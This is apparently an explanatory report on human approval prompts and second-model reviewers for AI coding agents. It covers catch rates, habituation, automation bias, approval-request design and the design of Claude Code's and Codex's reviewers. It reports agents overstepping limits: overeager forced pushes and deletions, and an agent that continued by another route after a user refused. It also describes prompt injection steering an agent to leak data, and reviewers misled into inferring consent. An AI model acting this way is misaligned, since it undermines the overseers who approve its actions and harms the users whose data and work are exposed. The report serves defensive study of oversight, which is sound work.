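The testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, while Yan's participants stopped most of a set of fairly mild oversteps. The seriousness of the actions can't explain this gap, since we would expect people to catch more of the worse ones.

The number of prompts can't explain much of the difference either. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some testers answered more than 50, but the testers caught only about 17% even at the start of a session.

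Wording is a more likely explanation. Anyone who reads English can understand "Read your private messages", but a shell command has to be interpreted, and someone in a hurry may notice only that it looks like the previous ones. What people thought their task was probably matters too. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas the testers had come for a coding study, where permission prompts interrupt the work. The testers also faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, while seven of Yan's 18 requests deserved a refusal.

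Nobody in either experiment had anything of their own to lose. This may have lowered both catch rates, though it doesn't explain the difference between them, and people might take more care over their own files. Research on visual search, where people look for a particular item in an image, offers some support for this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards make people less likely to overlook rare items. But Nick Davidov's family photos were at stake when he approved the deletion of "temporary office files", and care doesn't help much if the request conceals what is about to happen.

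The two experiments differ in all these respects, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Finding out would require varying them separately, for instance by showing half the testers the dangerous command and the other half a plain sentence about its effect.

### What an approval rate can show

Companies often cite a simpler number, the approval rate. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company argued that such a high rate suggests many users click through without reviewing each command. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

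Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect approver, who refuses that request and nothing else, has an approval rate of 99.9%. More generally, using the symbols of the cost formula in the previous section, the approval rate is

1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of harmful requests, c the catch rate and f the false-block rate. With p at 0.001, an approver who goes from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the rest depends on how many harmless requests people refuse. Here are four invented approvers who each receive 1,000 requests, one of them harmful.

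| Approver | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Often wants things done differently, and catches the harm | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Often wants things done differently, and misses the harm | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate, although one of them caught the only request that mattered. The reviewer model for Codex approved 713 of the 720 actions it received in OpenAI's snapshot, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is inattentive.

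Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. This is better evidence, because it shows that the same users are willing to refuse when they have an opinion. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and they may reject more plans simply because plans are wrong more often.

An approval rate also leaves out the prompts that people have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These choices change which requests are counted, so the rise from 93% to 97% over five months does not show that people became less attentive.

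Designers should be equally careful about treating a run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A tool that responds by offering to allow that kind of action permanently may turn a lapse of attention into a standing rule. Measuring attention requires including actions that ought to be refused and counting how often people approve them, as both experiments did.

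### Habituation

People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Researchers had documented this for security warnings well before AI agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students chose three apps from an online store, tried them and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and a quiz confirmed that the students knew which four. The researchers secretly controlled the store and had checked that the apps were safe, but the students believed the store was independent and might carry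 dangerous apps.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. They were randomly assigned to see either a warning that always looked the same or one whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing. By the end of the three weeks, the rejection rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one. Students may also have relaxed because nothing bad had happened to their phones, but this was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point difference must come from the warning's appearance.

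This study is especially relevant to approval gates because the students became habituated while seeing fewer than five warnings a day on average. Over a third of the warnings concerned risky apps, so risky apps were not rare enough to explain the problem.

Habituation can also affect a warning that someone has never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman online and dismissed a routine notification after each one. Each person saw one security warning, after either the first picture or the fifteenth. People who had dismissed 14 notifications paid the warning less attention and were less likely to heed it, and the effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notifications. To test whether fatigue was the cause, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. They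 concluded that the resemblance was responsible, not fatigue.

If that holds for coding agents, "approval fatigue" is a slightly misleading name, because the prompts would still look familiar after a rest, so resting would help only in part. The same effect may also explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly from the beginning. Anyone who has used a computer for years has dismissed thousands of boxes with a "yes" button, and the dangerous prompt looked exactly like the harmless ones around it.

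The experiment closest to Anthropic's is in *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014). It showed people the same dialog box repeatedly, then changed a line of text in it and measured the share of people who responded to the change. More repetition beforehand cut that share to a third. Two versions of the box resisted this effect, and both made people interact with the changed line before continuing.

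### Automation bias

An approval request amounts to a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. Automation bias therefore makes people more likely to approve the action.

AI agents can strongly influence even specialists. In an Anthropic experiment, reported in UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to judge whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand an advisory programme. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had instructed each agent to favour one option in every pair, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agents had no influence.

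Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Afterwards, 52% of questionnaire respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. As in Yan's study, people's impression of their own control was a poor guide to how much they had.

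The researchers assigned the preferences at random, so the influence is hard to dispute. It is less clear that anyone made a mistake, because both options were reasonable and people could sensibly follow a good argument for either. The researchers also instructed the agents to persuade, and they tested only one task.

A July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, tested how people respond to mistaken AI suggestions. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw an AI suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only a little, which suggests that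 having something to lose does little to help people resist bad suggestions.

Approvers are in a better position than these participants when they know something the agent doesn't, such as who else is using a branch, but they are in much the same position when they couldn't have written the command themselves.

### Rare targets

People tend to overlook things that seldom appear, even if they have no habit of clicking "yes" and don't particularly trust the machine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, although the targets were no harder to see. Trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose work often involves rare targets, show the same effect. Screening finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North America, according to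 *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

One explanation for missed targets is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to answer too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention instead. They tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

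A request to delete a production database is a rare target in this sense, and the comparison fits Anthropic's experiment better than Yan's. The comparison has limits, because screeners search a crowded picture for an object they would recognise at once, while an approver may read a line or two of text attentively and still not understand what the requested action would do.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one research team tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms.

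A gentler version of the same idea has since worked in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted targets in a search task and told people after each one whether they had found it. People then missed fewer of the rare targets. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind had appeared among the planted ones. If approval prompts work the same way, planting fake deletion commands should make engineers better at noticing deletions, but perhaps no better at noticing a password about to be posted on a public website.

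## Writing an approval request that a person can judge

Planted requests may make an approver more attentive, but attention helps little when the request omits the fact the decision depends on, as happened in some of the reported cases of damaged files. That fact often comes from several steps earlier in the agent's work.

### A harmless request at the end of a chain

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads planted instructions in a vendor's note, copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The agent may use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful approver who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it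 sends the auditor data that the user wanted to withhold.

The researchers call this a cumulative failure, because the action breaks the user's limit only in combination with earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Displaying the recipient's address in large type will help people catch local violations, but it won't help here because the auditor's address is correct. The problem can also occur without prompt injection, since an agent that misunderstood "summary totals" could produce the same file and request.

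### Four versions of the request

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to find out what an approver needs to see. The volunteers reviewed an agent's proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on proposals that broke the user's limits, for a total of 960 decisions.

Twenty people used each version of the request. The conventional prompt briefly described the action. Another version added the exact arguments (the inputs the agent passes to the tool, such as the file and the recipient). The chronological log also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's limit, listed the exact transfer, and stated directly above the buttons that the attachment came from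 raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also highlighted the events that supported this statement, which the approver could open.

| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
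| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Approvals of unsafe requests were 31 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the conventional prompt, while approvals of harmless requests were only 6 points lower, so people did not simply become more suspicious as they saw more. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. People who saw the log approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 66 of 120 for the conventional prompt, but they took more than twice as long and found the work considerably harder.

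The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. People approved 29 unsafe requests with the consequence display, ten fewer than with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which is compatible with no effect. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, describe it as exploratory, and don't report assigning people to the versions at random. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log, so the rearrangement is probably worth having even if it doesn't prevent more mistakes.

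The consequence display did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version. The researchers suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain these cases, and suggest a small diagram of the files or a step-by-step derivation.

Half of the requests in this experiment deserved refusal. In ordinary use, people rarely see harmful requests and develop approval fatigue, so the catch rates would probably be lower. The comparison between versions is more likely to hold in ordinary use, though nobody has tested it with rare violations.

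### Where the facts come from

The volunteers saw correct statements about each file's history. In a working system, software has to establish that history, and it can't rely on the agent's own account because the agent may be mistaken or misled. The researchers therefore built a monitor that records the calls the agent actually makes, with their inputs and effects.

The monitor tracks where each file came from. If L(x) is the set of original sources behind file x, and the agent writes a new file z after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies the rule

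L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent copied only part of the material. Renaming the invoice rows `report.csv` therefore doesn't hide their origin. Legitimate totals also come from the raw rows, so ancestry alone can't determine whether the file is allowed. The user's policy has to specify the allowed transformations, and the monitor checks the recorded transformations against that policy. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the history is incomplete, "unknown".

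In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 matching harmless cases, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The catch rate is 89.2% if "unknown" counts as a miss. If the software also blocks unknown cases, the catch rate rises to 94.2% and the false-block rate rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. The monitor caught 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones.

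The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. It caught 60% of cumulative violations without the links between files and 20% without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's policy, it caught 37.5%, and its false alarm rate on harmless cases rose to 12.5%. A generic warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the limit the user set.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs with two small open models as agents, blocking both violations and unknown cases cut the runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These results depend on the monitor seeing everything. When some events were missing from its record, it caught only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknown cases reduced completion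 of harmless tasks to 77%. An organisation whose agents use many outside services should expect such gaps. When the monitor misses a violation, the approver sees a request that looks safe.

### What approvers say they look at

The facts in a request also have to be where people will look. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, 32% check the named file, 25% concentrate on the command or title, and 21% approve by default. In the invoice example, someone who checks the file name would learn nothing from `report.csv`.

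In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but doesn't protect against an agent that reads private data. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and many were recruited through professional contacts and online communities. They probably overstate how carefully they read requests, so the survey is better evidence of which features they notice than of how often they notice them.

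Two of the study's recommendations concern how a request is worded. The first is that the request should say whether anyone can undo the action, and how, because participants judged a deletion very differently depending on whether they could reverse it. The second is about refusals. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusal. "No" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and most prompts have one button for both.

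### Faster checking and false confidence

An approver who finds a display helpful may trust it too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but like approvers, they had to find one important fact in a long record.

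In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display, a running list of its steps with summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

The researchers next tried three ways of summarising the record. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

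The final study compared the ordinary display with an improved checklist that marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown and linked it to the evidence. With the checklist, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271, but overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. Among people who wrongly accepted an answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

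The green check marks are a plausible cause. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green mark. The consequence display avoids both problems because it uses recorded calls and gives no verdict. People's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the chronological log. But its statements were always true in the experiment, and nobody has yet measured how often people would catch a false one.

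### A procedure for writing the request

The four design principles behind the consequence display become six instructions when handling gaps and binding the approval are listed separately.

1. Quote the user's limit in the user's own words. If the user set no limit, quote the original request, so that the approver can see what it leaves open.
2. Show the exact action, with the tool, the target and the recipient, taken from the pending call rather than the agent's description of it. If the target is a pattern, a variable or a list stored in a file, work out what it refers to and show that.
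3. State the combined consequence in a sentence or two that connect the action with the earlier steps that matter. Add whether someone can undo it.
4. Link each claim to the recorded event behind it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Don't leave the approver to guess which evidence is relevant.
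5. Show gaps as gaps. If the software can't tell where a file came from, say so, and don't let a missing fact look like a passed check.
6. Tie the approval to the arguments that the approver reviewed. Just before the call runs, the software should compare it with the approved version and ask again if anything has changed. This should include the contents of an attachment, because a file can change while its name stays the same.

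The case of the old branches from the first section shows the difference this makes. Suppose that the agent has written the names of the branches it wants to delete to a file, and the approver sees this:

> **Clean up stale branches**
> `xargs git push origin --delete < old-branches.txt`
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

The command deletes whatever the file lists, and the request doesn't show the list. A better version, with invented details, might read:

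> **You asked:** "clean up old branches"
> **The agent wants to:** delete 14 branches from the server you share with your team. [Show all 14]
> **How it chose them:** you named no branches. In step 3 the agent picked every branch with no changes in the last 30 days. [Show step 3] Colleagues created 9 of the 14.
> **Undoing it:** this machine has up-to-date copies of 5. The other 9 can come back only if someone else has a copy.
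> **Not known:** whether anyone still needs these branches.
> Delete these 14 / Don't delete these 14 / Don't delete anything on the server

The request states the effect without calling it forbidden. The researchers left a verdict out of their display so that it would contain no more information than the log. Their experiment therefore did not test whether a plain warning would have helped further. In a real product, a sentence such as "you did not ask for changes to shared branches" seems worth testing. The better version also drops the "don't ask again" option, because a standing permission would cover lists of branches that nobody has seen.

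Longer requests cost more to review. Under the earlier assumptions of a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, $90 an hour for the approver's time and $7.50 for each false block, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence display adds about $0.86 to the average review. About half of this is for the extra 17 seconds and half is for additional refusals of harmless actions. In the experiment, the consequence display raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. At those rates, it is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about $2,800, and the threshold will be higher if people catch less in ordinary use. For that reason, it makes sense to keep the display for shared servers, payments and outside recipients.

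### Approving a plan or approving steps

An agent can also give people more context by writing out a plan for them to accept or reject before the work begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't show that they judge plans better, because Anthropic doesn't report how many plans or requests should have been rejected.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured people's judgement of plans more directly. In the experiment, 248 people supervised an agent, built on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, through six simulated everyday tasks. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

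People were poor at spotting a bad plan. One task called for two currency transactions, but the plan combined them in a single step, so the agent carried out only one. When participants could not edit the plan, it failed every time, yet between 80% and 89% of them trusted it. Editing raised the success rate to only 10% to 13%. It also lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. When nobody checked the individual steps, editing reduced correct results in an alarm-setting task from 95% to 75%.

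Reviewing the steps clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Success rose from 3–6% without step review to 22–23% with it. GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, so these rates don't show how often today's agents succeed. The willingness to trust a plausible plan is consistent with a study of a much newer model, in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

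Approving a plan can't replace reviewing its consequential steps, because things can go wrong after the approval. In the invoice example, a plan to reconcile the invoices, write a report and send it to the auditor would have been acceptable, and the raw rows entered the report only later. Plan approval is more useful for settling the user's limits while they are easy to state. If the plan says that the auditor gets summary totals only, the request to send the file can quote that line.

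Plans also change as agents run into obstacles. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. This would let them find a new recipient or a wider deletion without rereading the whole plan. An early mistake can also spoil every later step. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end.

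## Building a second-model reviewer of actions

A person needs about half a minute to judge an approval request that has enough context for a sound decision, which is too long to spend on every shell command an agent runs. A reviewer model can make most of these decisions instead. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, sends its reviewer nearly every action except read-only calls and edits in the project folder. Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released a month later, uses a reviewer only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox.

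### A fast filter and a reasoning stage

A reviewer that reasons in writing before it answers wrongly blocks fewer actions, but it costs more and delays the agent. Anthropic therefore runs its reviewer in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the conversation and the proposed action and outputs a single token (the smallest piece of text a model produces) meaning "block" or "allow". Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run at once. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action runs. Only the closing instruction differs between the two readings, so the server can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first.

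Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full process on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

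The reasoning stage can release an action that the filter flagged, but it can't stop one that the filter allowed, so adding it lowers false blocks and raises misses. Of the 10,000 ordinary calls, the filter flagged about 850, and the reasoning stage released all but about 40 of those. It also released about 39 of the data leaks that the filter caught. On a task with 500 harmless calls to review, the filter alone would stop the agent more than 40 times, and the two stages together would stop it about twice.

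The 17% is the least certain figure in the table. It represents nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, so the filter's 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new cases.

A designer can choose a different balance for different actions. For example, a team whose agents work near a live database could treat the filter's decision as final for deletions there, accepting the extra false blocks, and use the reasoning stage for everything else.

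Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March. It first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the agent's own model requests, and newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The August announcement reports other tests, covered in the later section on testing, but it doesn't repeat the three measurements in the table, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer still misses 17% of overeager actions.

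### A reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Codex's reviewer has fewer decisions to make because most of the agent's work stays inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the reviewer judges requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, edit files elsewhere on the machine or open a new website. It also judges some calls to connected services. When Codex operates desktop applications directly, the user still approves access to each application.

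The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the acting model is optimised to finish the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate model call only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and adjust it separately. At release, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended.

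| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| Runs in the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test set, with at least one action denied | 96.1% |

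In a sample of its employees' sessions from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. This is roughly the false-block rate, but only if the users were right. People approve many actions they should refuse, so some of these denials may have been correct.

OpenAI made up the dangerous cases because its own traffic contained too few. The researchers say that most of the deletions and tampering the reviewer missed weren't serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but the team that built the reviewer also decided which of its misses counted.

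Codex's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions and Claude Code's 17% can't be used to rank the two, because one was measured on synthetic cases and the other on actions an agent actually attempted.

A reviewer at the boundary depends on where the user draws that boundary, because commands that match an allow rule never reach the reviewer. If the reviewer receives too many mundane requests, OpenAI advises adding particular folders to the sandbox or allow rules for exact commands such as `cargo test`. Users often write broader rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one employee had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

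Codex's reviewer has changed too. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an April change that replaced the general GPT-5.4 setting with a dedicated one named `codex-auto-review`, which should make it easier for OpenAI to replace the model behind it. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an update on 5 August with safer review defaults for models that have strong hacking abilities. The rates in the table describe the April version, so an organisation that installs either reviewer today should treat the published figures as a starting point for its own test.

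### What the reviewer reads

The two companies made different choices about how much of the session to show the reviewer.

| Part of the session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Results of tool calls | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |

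Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages because they could persuade the reviewer to allow a bad action. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion earlier, or that a file is certainly its own, and the reviewer may believe it. Leaving out tool results protects the reviewer from prompt injection, because they are the main way planted instructions enter a session.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In the earlier branch example, the reviewer would see the deletion but not the list of branches the agent chose from.

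When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. These results support leaving out the agent's account, though they come from one company's reviewer and a small set of cases.

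Later versions give the reviewer some of the missing facts without the text. The software checks for unsaved work before a destructive command and, according to Anthropic's August announcement, also checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Developers can use a script to attach their own facts to a tool result. The script should report facts the software has established, such as who owns a job, because copying text from a web page would undo the protection.

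The reviewer also reads the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, as the agent does, so a line such as "never force push" steers both. A badly worded line also steers both, and the reviewer then won't provide an independent check.

Leaving tool results out of the reviewer's input protects only the reviewer, since the agent still reads them. A separate program scans each result before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. An injected instruction then has to avoid detection by the scan and lead the agent to an action that the reviewer judges safe and in line with the user's request.

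Codex's reviewer can use tool results to confirm, for instance, that the agent created the file it is trying to delete. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The drawback is that it also reads text from outside the session and the agent's description of its own work. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say whether its wider view of the session was the reason.

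### Block rules, exceptions and hard denials

The instructions for Claude Code's reviewer combine a fixed text with three lists that users and organisations can edit: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Under the fixed text, the reviewer should judge what a command would do. It should evaluate the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treat several commands joined in one line as a single action.

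The current version applies its rules in four steps, as Anthropic's configuration guide sets out.

1. A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending data, such as code or secrets, to outside destinations.
2. An ordinary block rule stops the action unless an exception or the user's consent applies. Live deployments and forced overwrites of a repository's history come under these rules.
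3. An exception lifts an ordinary block for a routine pattern, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
4. Explicit consent lifts any remaining ordinary block if the user's message describes the exact action.

With a hard denial, the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which is where it makes most of its mistakes. But a user with a good reason to send a file somewhere can't lift the block by saying so, and has to switch to another mode or run the command personally. A model still decides whether an action counts as a leak and can miss one, so actions that must never run still need a deny rule.

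By default, the reviewer treats everything as external except the working folder and the servers already configured for that repository, so it may block a harmless upload to the company's own storage. To prevent this, organisations describe their trusted repositories, storage and internal addresses in ordinary sentences. Anthropic says that adding the company's code-hosting account and main internal services resolves the most common false blocks.

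These lists are easy to weaken by accident. A custom list replaces the built-in one unless it includes a marker that keeps the defaults, so someone who adds one block rule without the marker discards all the built-in rules of that type. An individual developer's exception can also override an organisation's ordinary block rule, but not its hard denials. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored inside a project because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions.

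### How vague words become consent

This example illustrates the most common miss. The user's words, "clean up the PR", and the reviewer's mistake come from Anthropic, and the other details are invented.

A developer has an open pull request with eleven small commits (saved sets of changes), and a colleague has added a twelfth to the copy on the server. The developer tells an agent to "clean up the PR". The agent combines the eleven commits into one on the developer's machine and tries to push the result, but the server rejects it because the two histories no longer match. The agent then proposes a forced push, which would replace the server's history with the one on the developer's machine and remove the colleague's commit from the branch.

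The fast filter flags the command. The reasoning stage identifies it as a forced push that would overwrite history, which a rule blocks. No exception applies, so the stage checks for consent. It treats "clean up the PR" as consent, on the grounds that a tidy history is part of a clean pull request, and allows the command.

The reviewer established that the action fits the request, when it should have established that the user accepted what the action would destroy. "Clean up the PR" could mean rewriting the description, deleting leftover test code, fixing the formatting or combining the commits. Only combining the commits calls for a forced push, and a developer who wanted that might still not know about the colleague's work. Anthropic found a similar mistake in sessions where the reviewer treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a later, comparable one.

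The error rates fit this account. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the miss rate rose to 17% when Anthropic added the reasoning stage. The reasoning stage therefore cleared about three in five of the missed actions after the filter had flagged them. The reasoning that corrects false alarms may also lead the model to infer consent that the user never gave.

Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. Its current documentation sets a strict standard for consent. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because it names no branch, but "force-push this branch" does. A model still has to apply that standard, and Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for cases like this one.

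An ask rule for pushes avoids the problem by sending the command to a person, even in auto mode, but it misses a push that the agent writes another way. For teams that need a firmer check, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command. The agent can also state the loss in its question, so that a plain yes covers it: "This will replace the branch's history on the server and remove one commit by a colleague. Should I force-push it?"

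### When one agent gives work to another

A reviewer can also mistake an instruction for consent when one agent delegates part of its task to another. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message. Suppose a user asks why some tests are slow, and the agent tells a second agent to delete the old test databases. A reviewer that saw only the second session would conclude that the user had requested the deletion.

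When one agent delegates a task to a second, Claude Code's reviewer checks the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then reviews the second agent's actions under the same rules as any others. In newer versions, it also reviews messages between agents before they are delivered.

The check at the end is there because something the second agent read may have diverted it partway through. The check can only attach a warning. If the reviewer isn't available, the first agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. By contrast, the software denies an action when the verdict on it is missing. Designers who rely on delegation should put their strictest checks on the task and the individual actions.

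### After a denial

A false block would be disruptive if it ended the session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 500 harmless calls to review has about an 87% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Both products therefore return the denial to the agent and let it look for a safer route. OpenAI's software passes on the reviewer's reasons, and in the company's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

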